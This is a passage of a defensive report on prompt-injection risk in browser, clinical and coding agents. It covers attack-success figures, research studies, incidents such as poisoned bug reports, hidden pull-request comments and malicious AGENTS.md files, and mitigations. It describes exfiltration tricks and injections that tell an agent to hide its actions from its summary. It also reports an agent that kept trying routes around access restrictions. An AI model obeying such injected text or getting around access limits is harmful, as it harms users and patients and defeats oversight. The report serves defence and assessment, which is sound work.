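The most detailed figures for browser attacks come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. The company prepared 129 test environments that its models had not seen in training. Each contained an injection written by a professional red-teamer and placed where the agent was certain to read it. The attacker had ten attempts per environment, and a program checked whether the harmful action occurred. The results below are for models running in Claude Cowork with extended reasoning switched on.

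| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode adds two layers of protection. Classifiers check each tool's output for signs of an injection, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. These layers helped Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 far more than they helped the two models that already resisted injections well.

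Anyone who chooses a model by its general ability may get one that is easier to attack. When both models were unprotected, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5, although Mythos 5 is stronger in several areas, including cybersecurity.

Anthropic's earlier system card, from May, listed a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Both cards listed 31.5% without safeguards, so the drop from 0.5% to 0.08% probably comes from a change in the safeguards. VentureBeat also notes that the rate with safeguards applies to Anthropic's own products. A company that builds a browser agent directly on the model through Anthropic's API does not get those safeguards, so the figure to plan with is 31.5%.

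Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts has limits too. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.2%. But the ten attempts on each environment have a lot in common. If each environment counts as one trial, up to about 2.3% of similar environments could still have an attack that works within ten attempts. Whether that is low enough depends on what the agent can do.

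OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a smaller browsing test. The agent had a browsing task and could find a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra opened or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate does not predict how often it would follow such instructions in normal use. The rate is also not comparable with Anthropic's rates.

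### Checking outgoing addresses

The simplest check is a list of approved domains, which ordinary software enforces before requesting an address. This stops an assistant from sending data to an unapproved server. But the ForcedLeak and Claude Cowork demonstrations both sent data to approved domains.

A stricter check allows the agent to open a page only if its whole address is already in a public index. This prevents the model from making up an address that contains a diagnosis, but its choice of pages can still reveal information. An attacker could publish ten ordinary pages, one for each digit, and have the agent spell out a six-digit login code by opening the matching pages in sequence. Limiting how many pages the agent opens from one site would slow this attack, but it would also hinder normal research.

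Neither check would have stopped the Comet attack, in which the agent posted the stolen code on Reddit, a site the user was already visiting. A browser agent that can write on public sites needs checks on both what it writes and which sites it visits.

### Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

Some designs limit what a prompt injection can change if it misleads a model. In one such design, a model that sees only the user's request writes the plan. A second model reads the web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and passes the second model's answers along as data. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, works roughly this way.

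If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the first model plans to search, collect the prices, pick the lowest and ask the user before booking. A malicious page can make the second model report a false price, so the user may be offered the wrong flight, but the page cannot make the agent open the user's email because that step is not in the plan.

This design works best when the steps are known in advance. In browsing, the next step often depends on a page's text or the position of its buttons, and a planner that must read the page to decide what to do is again exposed to injections. The design also cannot protect against false information, such as the fake camera reviews.

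Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard instead restores the same-origin policy for agents. It labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and the labels carry over to whatever the agent writes from it. Before the agent enters text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user. In the researchers' tests in BrowserOS, this cut leaks to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time, with no clear loss in the agent's ability to finish ordinary tasks.

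SOPGuard would have flagged the Comet attack, which moved a code from Gmail to Reddit. It would probably have missed the resignation letter, because the agent read the malicious email and sent the letter from the same mailbox, so no data moved between sites. Tracking data in this way is generally called information-flow control. Other researchers are working on related methods, including *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents.

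An easier way to isolate an agent is to limit what it can access. OpenAI recommends using logged-out mode when a task does not need the user's accounts, and otherwise logging in only to the sites the task requires. It also advises giving narrow instructions, since a broad one such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for an attacker to misdirect the agent. Chaikin and Sahib want browsers to separate agent mode clearly from ordinary browsing so that users don't start it by accident. Sahib reports in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

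### Approval before consequential steps

Both companies also want the agent to ask the user before it sends an email or buys something. OpenAI tested agents with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the model when to ask the user. The tests took place in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and measured unintended outcomes, not attacks. Every task could be done safely, but the instructions were ambiguous, the files had similar names and the permissions were complicated.

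| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the types tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

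The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but Astra's by only about an eighth. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, so it may already have been avoiding most of the mistakes the policy prevents. The policy worked best on transactions, perhaps because a purchase clearly needs permission. Astra's rate of disclosing private data did not fall. If an agent misidentifies a file or its recipient, nothing prompts it to ask for permission before sharing.

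In these tests, the model determined when the policy applied. A hijacked model could bypass it, so to protect against attackers, software outside the model should hold every outgoing message or payment until the user responds. People still approve too many requests, as Anthropic's study of developers showed, so each request should show the exact recipient and the full text. A user who asked for an out-of-office reply could then notice that the email awaiting approval was a resignation.

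## Assessing healthcare tools

A doctor approving a discharge summary may overlook a missing allergy because everything else looks right. Such an error can injure the patient even if no data leaks, and a hospital cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Hospitals must also read documents from many outsiders.

An assessor has to consider attacks that change a healthcare tool's answers, as well as theft and unauthorised actions. The evidence for attacks that change answers comes from laboratory tests, and none of the real incidents reported so far were of this kind.

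### Attacks on the patient's question

The best-known test is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). It uses 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for help. The attacker's goals range from promoting red ginseng to a diabetic patient to recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

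Each conversation had six turns. In the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, software added the attacker's text to the patient's message. In some scenarios, this text used details of the patient's condition to make the treatment seem suitable. In the most dangerous scenarios, it cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn.

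The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three lightweight models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), producing 108 conversations with an injection and 108 without. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the attacked conversations (94.4%) and four of the control conversations (3.7%). The attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model still gave the unsafe recommendation at turn six, after the patient had asked about safety.

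In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. This time, code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message. The attack worked in 5 of 5 runs on GPT-5, 5 of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other Claude run, the injected material appeared in the conversation, but the model then corrected itself. None of the control runs produced the unsafe recommendation.

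These results show that a model can give dangerous advice when an attacker writes part of the user's message. But the main test relies on malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension. Code with that access could probably also change the displayed answer without involving the model, so a more resistant model would not fully protect the patient. Lee and colleagues point out that a compromised plug-in could alter messages in a similar way.

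Five runs per model is also a very small sample. Even if the runs were independent, 5 out of 5 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 55%, and 4 out of 5 with one of about 34%. All 15 runs used the same scenario. The paper's breakdown by severity is also uncertain, because its methods section lists five extremely harmful scenarios but its results section counts four.

### The same kind of text in a document

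Hospitals have more reason to worry about malicious text in the documents a tool reads than in the user's question. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared the two on 13 open models, using retrieved documents such as a false guideline update. Another language model graded the clinical harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The table shows results for six of the models. "Severe" means a grade of 3 or 4, and "moderate" means a grade of 2.

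| Model | Severe harm, text in question | Severe harm, text in document | Moderate or severe harm, text in document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.1% | 12.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 20.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |

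Severe harm was less common for every model when the text was in a document. The two kinds of attack used different medical questions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the 94.4% success rate against lightweight chatbots is probably a poor estimate of how often a poisoned referral letter would succeed. Moderate harm remained common, so an assessor reading a vendor's test results needs to know how harmful an answer had to be to count as a successful attack.

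Larger models were not consistently safer. In the document test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen caused less severe harm than the 7-billion-parameter version, but the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one. Specialized training on medical text did not help either. All six medical models had higher rates of severe harm in this test than six of the seven general models.

The exact rates are less reliable than these comparisons. The grading model often returned unusable output, which the researchers counted as harmful. Every test also gave the model the poisoned document at the start, so the rates don't reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there.

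A planted document can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added to each of 591 exam-style cases a passage arguing for a wrong answer. Some passages gave orders, but most were written to persuade. Averaged over eight kinds of passage, Qwen3.8-27B switched to the attacker's choice in 28.7% of the cases it had answered correctly, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 52.2%.

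Some medical systems have several AI agents discuss a case, as a team of doctors would. This did not reliably protect one such system, which did slightly better than a single model when it ran on Qwen (26.8%) but worse when it ran on Llama (60.9%). The agents all read the same poisoned record, so they tended to agree on the same wrong answer. With Llama, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one-fifth of cases without an attack and almost two-thirds with one.

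Existing defences mostly look for instructions, so they miss notes that read like ordinary clinical opinion. A note attributing the wrong decision to a specialist team succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the best existing defence against it.

When a system had followed the attacker, Sakib and colleagues separately asked the same model whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported the planted text, and it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of these cases. The researchers used this check in a defence that separates findings from opinions, compares the opinions with the findings and removes any that the findings don't support. The defence cut attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean cases. However, it relies on the findings being genuine, so a forged blood test would probably be harder to catch than a forged opinion.

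### Instructions hidden in scans

Scans often come from outside imaging centres, on discs or through shared servers. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, by Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), tested whether text hidden in such images could stop a model from reporting cancer. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They made 594 attacks on four models, placing an instruction to report a healthy organ in the accompanying text, the image itself or the image before it. Some of the text in the images was tiny or almost the same colour as its background.

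| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models date from 2024 and missed many cancers even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them alone to read scans. The sample was also small. But the attack worked on every type of image, and for GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint text was about as harmful as clear text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less affected by faint text, missing 33% of cancers with it and 58% with clear text.

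Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to behave ethically and using a second copy of each model as a supervisor. Neither method helped three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. An assessor can test a current tool by adding faint, harmless text to a practice scan and checking whether the text affects the report.

### Medical products with altered instructions or training

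Many medical chatbots are a general model with a system prompt that the buyer never sees. A dishonest supplier, or an attacker who breaks into the supplier's system, could change this prompt. Yang and colleagues added a malicious instruction to GPT-4o's prompt and tested the model on real patient notes. It recommended dangerous drug combinations for 61.2% of patients, up from 1.0% and almost the same as the 60.2% they got with poisoned fine-tuning. It also recommended vaccination for 6.5% of patients instead of 88.1%, and MRI scans for 93.5% instead of 29.9%.

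Newer models were no more resistant. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 did worse than Llama 2. One older medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, recommended the dangerous combination for only 11.4% of patients after the prompt attack, but the researchers found that it was simply bad at following instructions. Poisoned fine-tuning raised that rate to 74.1%.

Rewording the input exposed some of the tampering. When the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase each prompt before answering it, the attack success rate fell by an average of 33 percentage points for altered prompts and 43 for poisoned fine-tuning. The drop for poisoned fine-tuning shrank to about 10 points when the attacker included paraphrases in the training data. A buyer can still use rewording as a simple check by running the same patient notes in different wording and looking for large changes in the advice.

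Yang and colleagues recommend making all prompts visible to users and using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. A hospital could contractually require its supplier to disclose the system prompt and every later change to it. It could also retest the model after each update on the same set of invented patient cases with known correct answers.

### Agents that read and write patient records

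Agents that work in electronic health records can be given broad access. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of such agents, they can search notes, test results and prescriptions, and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

An agent may read more than it needs without anyone noticing. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) planted unique fake identifiers in 100 invented patient records and logged every time a model looked them up. They tested five models on nine tasks, varying the written privacy policy and how they pressured the model to look up the identifiers. Some tasks could be done without knowing who the patient was.

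On those tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus still looked up identifying details in 11% to 38% of trials. The strictest policy reduced this to between 1.3% and 6.7%. In roughly half to nine-tenths of the remaining lookups, the identifiers did not appear in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed those lookups. Falsely telling a model that someone had approved the workflow was the most effective way to get it to look up identifying details. The extra lookups did not clearly improve the answers.

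In tests by Lee, Banerjee and Lee, Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary lookups, and GPT-5.5 made none under the two strictest policies. But Opus skipped 15.4% of the lookups it needed under one policy, which could mean an incomplete answer for a real patient. A check before each lookup almost eliminated hidden access by DeepSeek, the only model tested with the check. A fixed rule based on the type of task worked as well as a second language model, though the researchers had given the rule the correct answer for each task. They did not test instructions planted in documents, so an assessor should repeat the test with a note containing such instructions and read the access log.

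Limiting an agent's permissions does less to protect what it writes than to keep patient records private. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) built an agent that writes medical reports, including Covid-19 diagnoses, and attacked it before and after a redesign that gave each part only the tools and data it needed. The redesign cut the success rate of attacks through the text fields of a patient's record from 42% to 25%, and of attacks through a poisoned knowledge base from 31% to 10%. The redesigned system disclosed no patient records, but 32 of the 35 attacks that still worked changed the Covid-19 diagnosis. Permission checks cannot prevent this because the agent must be allowed to write the diagnosis.

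In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an automated attacker and simulated patient records. Using outside content and tools, the attacker succeeded 46.9% of the time against an agent running GPT-5.2 and 36.9% against one running GPT-5.4. The newer model was much better at ordinary tasks, completing 86.1% of them compared with 66.4%. But the attacker made the GPT-5.4 agent order a needlessly expensive test in 84.6% of attempts and an expensive drug in 86.2%. Attempts to order an absurd number of tests failed every time against most models, perhaps because such orders are more obviously wrong than a single unnecessary test.

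Even without an attack, when a user simply told the agents to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, they complied about 47% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 complied 66.7% of the time. None of the agents gave out unnecessary personal details when asked just as plainly. Chen and colleagues suspect that safety training covers privacy much better than allergies. An agent that can prescribe therefore needs an ordinary drug-allergy check in the software around it, and it must not be able to switch off the check or edit the allergy list the check uses.

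A document can also become unsafe after a hospital approves it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's memory linked to an online document that outsiders could edit. Someone later added malicious instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. A hospital that wants an agent to follow an online treatment protocol can avoid this by storing a fixed copy and reviewing each new version.

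### Note-takers and patient chatbots

An ambient note-taker records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Anything said near the microphone becomes part of the model's input, so the attack surface includes the room. A visitor could in principle speak an instruction to the model, and assessors should test for this even though the documented disputes concern where the recordings go.

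These recordings can be extremely private. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly record sessions with AI, which worries both patients and practitioners. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin (2026) reported in November 2026 on a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital over the note-taker Abridge. The suit alleges that the hospital let the vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its own products. The allegation remains unproven, but it gives buyers reason to settle in the contract where the audio goes, how long the vendor keeps it and whether the vendor may train on it.

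A note-taker can also send an accurate summary to the wrong people. In 2024 an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. According to *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), the assistant transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. The leak required no attack, and the hospital could have prevented it by removing former staff from the invitation and blocking unapproved assistants from meetings.

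Consumer health chatbots usually hold less data than a hospital's tools, but no clinician checks their answers. Lee and colleagues' experiment also had no clinician oversight, so it is most relevant to these chatbots. A patient may be unable to tell that a guideline cited in support of a drug is invented. An assessor can test a chatbot by pasting fabricated evidence into a question and checking whether it still warns against a drug that is unsafe for the patient. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the assessor should also use two accounts to check whether one patient can extract what another has said. Goh and colleagues advise keeping each logged-in user's memory separate to prevent this.

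### Loss of service

An attack can harm patients just by making a tool unavailable, especially if staff have stopped using the older way of finding records. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk analysis of a healthcare system, lists floods of long requests and agents stuck in endless loops as possible causes of an outage.

A planted document can start such a loop, so the attacker may not need to send many requests. Suppose a hospital's system can handle 60 model calls a minute. If a poisoned letter puts 30 agents into loops that each make two calls a minute, they use all of that capacity. A limit on steps per task would stop this.

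Goh and colleagues recommend limiting requests from each IP address and giving essential services priority when demand is high. But computers in one hospital often share an address, so a limit meant for a single attacker could lock out a whole ward. Limits per user and per task are safer. Staff also need a way to open the patient record directly when the assistant is down, which the assessor can check by switching the assistant off during a trial.

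### What has happened in practice

Most of the reported incidents began with staff who put patient data into AI tools without permission. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Johns Hopkins had notified the patients after a worker used an unapproved AI tool. Weill Cornell Medicine found out on September 6 that staff had entered radiology data into AI tools in June, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026). The data included record numbers and clinical details but no names.

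The Taiwanese news report *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, by 葉 (2026), describes two further cases at mental health facilities run by Washington State. In one, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing names, diagnoses and medications, and the facility notified the families of 12 patients. The other case affected four patients.

Unapproved use seems to be common. In a survey of 250 security and AI officials in healthcare, reported by Bettelheim, 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, is a security company with an interest in the problem. Offering staff a useful, approved tool may be a better defence than a ban, because many staff were only trying to save time on paperwork.

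In another incident, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for Australian health spending figures gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the agent kept trying other routes when it met access restrictions. OpenAI noticed in August and first notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and an Australian investigation was continuing in late September. OpenAI says the agent was working on an internal evaluation, so this was not a hijacked hospital tool. But the delay shows why a hospital needs its own access logs and cannot wait for the vendor to report a problem.

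None of these incidents involved prompt injection, and there appears to be no documented case of a patient harmed by such an attack on a clinical tool. This is only weak evidence that the tools are safe. If malicious instructions in a letter changed a summary and the patient later became ill, staff might blame an ordinary clerical mistake. A hospital can investigate properly only if it has kept the documents the model read, the draft it produced and the changes the clinician made.

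### Clinician approval

Goh and colleagues call human review the most critical layer of their proposed defence. Clusmann and colleagues also want people to check critical decisions. Neither group nor any of the other experiments described here measured how often a clinician would catch a manipulated answer.

The closest evidence concerns programmers, only 13.6% of whom refused a plainly dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Clinicians might do better because they train for years to question a diagnosis, or worse because manipulated medical advice can look entirely reasonable. In Yang and colleagues' study, some of the attacked models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, and others suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A doctor who knew the patient would probably object, but one who had only the model's fluent explanation might not.

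Review therefore works best when the clinician has information that did not come from the model. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check the model's note of the consultation against her own memory. But if the model summarizes a 200-page record she has never read, she cannot spot a missing allergy without opening the record, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

If an injection changes a fraction s of the drafts it reaches and reviewers catch a fraction c of the changes, then s × (1 − c) of the attempts succeed. Kearns' redesigned system still failed in 25% of attacks through patient records. At that rate, 5% of attempts would succeed if reviewers caught 80% of the changes, and 20% would succeed if the changes were plausible and reviewers caught only 20%. Both catch rates are invented, and a hospital has to measure its own.

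A hospital can test how well reviewers catch the tool's mistakes by putting known errors into practice drafts and counting how many they find. The errors should include omissions and plausible dose changes as well as obvious mistakes, and the reviewers should work at their normal speed. The hospital can then try changes to the screen, such as linking each statement to its source or having ordinary software show the allergy list beside the draft. If reviewers still miss most of the errors, the hospital should set the tool's permissions as if nobody were checking its work.

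## Assessing software development tools

A programmer approving an agent's code has much the same difficulty as a doctor approving a summary, because code can run perfectly and still contain a security flaw. The model may introduce such flaws on its own. An attacker may also hijack the agent while it works, or tamper with its software and add-ons. Coding tools, unlike clinical tools, have already been tampered with in real attacks, some of which reached thousands of people.

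### Insecure code

In 2021, when GitHub Copilot could only complete code as a programmer typed, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested it in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an easy continuation would introduce a well-known weakness, such as pasting a visitor's text into a database command. Copilot produced 1,689 complete programs, about 40% of them vulnerable. It usually wrote a safe database command if the file already contained one, and an unsafe command if the file contained an unsafe one.

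Newer models write much better code, but the security of that code has improved more slowly. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each of the 80 tasks could be solved safely or with a particular weakness, and an automated scan found that weakness in 45% of the answers. Almost all recent models wrote code that compiled, but neither newer nor larger models wrote clearly safer code.

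The type of weakness mattered more. Models avoided SQL injection about 80% of the time, but they failed 86% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which a site displays a visitor's text without cleaning it, letting an attacker run a program in other visitors' browsers. The usual protection against SQL injection is to write the database command in a standard way. To prevent cross-site scripting, a model has to work out which text came from a visitor, which often means checking code elsewhere in the project.

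Longer reasoning seems to help models write secure code. In Veracode's October 2025 update, GPT-5 passed 70% of the security tests, while a version without extended reasoning passed 52%. But the average across models was only about 55% in Veracode's spring 2026 update. Veracode, which sells code scanners, built every task around a possible mistake, so these figures do not mean that 45% of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

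Security scanners can raise false alarms. To avoid this problem, *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested the finished programs by attacking them. Models had to write the server side of a small web application in each of 392 tasks. The benchmark checked whether each application worked, then tried to break into it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a working application 62% of the time. Across the models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications.

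Agents that edit existing projects did even worse in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). Each of its 200 tasks was to add a feature to an open-source project in which a human programmer had introduced a vulnerability while adding the same feature. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. Adding hints about the likely vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem. Because the study only used tasks where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability, it can't show whether agents write less secure code than programmers in general.

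The gap between correctness and security is probably due largely to training. Model developers can reward a model when its code passes a project's tests, but a missing security check rarely makes a test fail. They could reward secure code too, and the models in these studies are all older than GPT-6 Astra. A buyer can assess a current agent by asking it to write features whose original version had a security flaw, then testing whether each feature works and whether the code has the same flaw.

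### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of other people's code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, because they generate a plausible name instead of looking one up. An attacker can register that name and upload malicious code under it, a technique security researchers call slopsquatting.

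*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names by having 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in that code, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The best open model, a DeepSeek model with only 1 billion parameters, had a rate of 13.63%. Some CodeLlama models invented more than a third of the names they used.

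To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs to predict which ones a model will give other people. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a popular model common programming questions several times and register the invented names that recur.

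Most invented package names do no harm, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, and the agent doesn't get the error that would have revealed the mistake. In an early demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models often invented. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and he found that an Alibaba project recommended it in its installation instructions.

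The models Spracklen and colleagues tested are now old, and an agent that can search a registry should invent fewer package names. They also fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, which reduced its rate of invented names to 2.66% but made its code worse. Ordinary software can catch invented names without affecting the model's code by checking each name against a list of packages the company has approved. Checking only that a package exists is not enough, because a malicious package would also pass.

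### How strangers' text reaches the agent

A coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in a project, such as those for installing it. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) exploited this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a demonstration published on June 25 for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. In the demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installs the project and tries to use it, but the program stops with an error message naming a set-up command. When the agent runs this command, a script fetches more commands from an internet record that the attacker controls and runs them.

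The attacker then controls the computer with the developer's permissions and can read any passwords and access keys stored there. Nothing in the project's files is openly malicious, so a scanner is unlikely to flag them, and the attacker can change the fetched commands at any time. Hall and Engelbrecht did not measure how often the attack works. They want agents to show users everything a set-up command will run, including anything it downloads. Many human programmers would fall for the same attack, since they also run commands recommended in error messages. But a human might hesitate over an unfamiliar project, while an agent can go through all the steps in a few seconds.

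Attackers can also reach coding agents through error reports. Many companies use Sentry to collect crash reports from their websites and apps. Each app contains a public key for submitting reports, so anyone who looks at a website's code can use the key to submit a false report. In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, planted reports containing a fake "Resolution" section that looked like Sentry's own advice. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that when a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through the Model Context Protocol and runs the attacker's code.

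Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that its attack had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Arena's rate for coding agents was only 2.51%, but it included every attempt, even rough first drafts, whereas Tenet was presumably reusing an attack it had already refined. More than 100 agents ran Tenet's test code, some of them at large companies. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose public keys would accept a planted bug report. The attack may not reach all of them, because it works only if a developer there connects an agent to Sentry.

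Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the cause, but it added a filter for one string. Sentry has a point, since a crash report has to include text from outside. But rewording an attack would probably get it past such a narrow filter. The agents still ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

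An attacker can also use an agent to gain a more senior colleague's access. Programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, which someone else reviews before merging it into the project. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, describes a demonstration that Manifold Security published on July 21. Manifold hid a comment in the description of a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The web page does not display such comments, but an agent receives them with the rest of the description.

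When a reviewer asked an agent to check the pull request, the agent approved it, started a software release in a different project, and then posted the contents of a confidential page where the attacker could read them. The hidden comment also included an instruction to leave these actions out of the agent's summary. The attack worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Microsoft had already built a defence that marks untrusted text for the model, but it covered release logs and internal pages, not pull request descriptions. When Manifold published its findings, Microsoft had acknowledged the report but had not released a fix.

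In these cases a developer starts the agent, but many projects also run agents automatically whenever a stranger opens an issue, which is a public bug report or request. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which can run an agent this way, could leak the access keys of the system it ran on. The agent's command tool ran in a restricted environment without the keys, but its file-reading tool did not. Microsoft showed in a laboratory that an issue containing malicious instructions could exploit this gap. It reported the flaw to Anthropic on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5.

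An agent that checks code for security problems must also read anything an attacker has written in it. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads injections through a library's source code and hijacks Claude Code or Codex when they assess the library. The attack works in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's similar review mode, without any plugins or connectors. Auto mode stopped all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts, but the AI Now attack suggests buyers should not treat that result as a guarantee.

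### Attacks outside the laboratory

Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public projects. In one, an attacker copied a well-known documentation project and got its AI bot to add invisible malicious code to a page. If the project had published the page, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to practise.

Another attempt reached a real user's computer. Coding agents automatically follow AGENTS.md, a file in which developers put standing instructions for a project. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) explains that the file contained instructions for Codex to change its settings, connect to the attacker's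 server and install a malicious package. Forever's product blocked the package, and npm later removed it. When Forever reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. Codex follows the file only in folders it trusts, so a developer can reduce the risk by never starting an agent in Downloads.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises the most damaging case, which the security firm Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned package and, once installed, it stole access keys and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a self-copying program, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal projects. The worm also poisoned a package the company published, which caused a further infection.

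### Agents that go beyond their task

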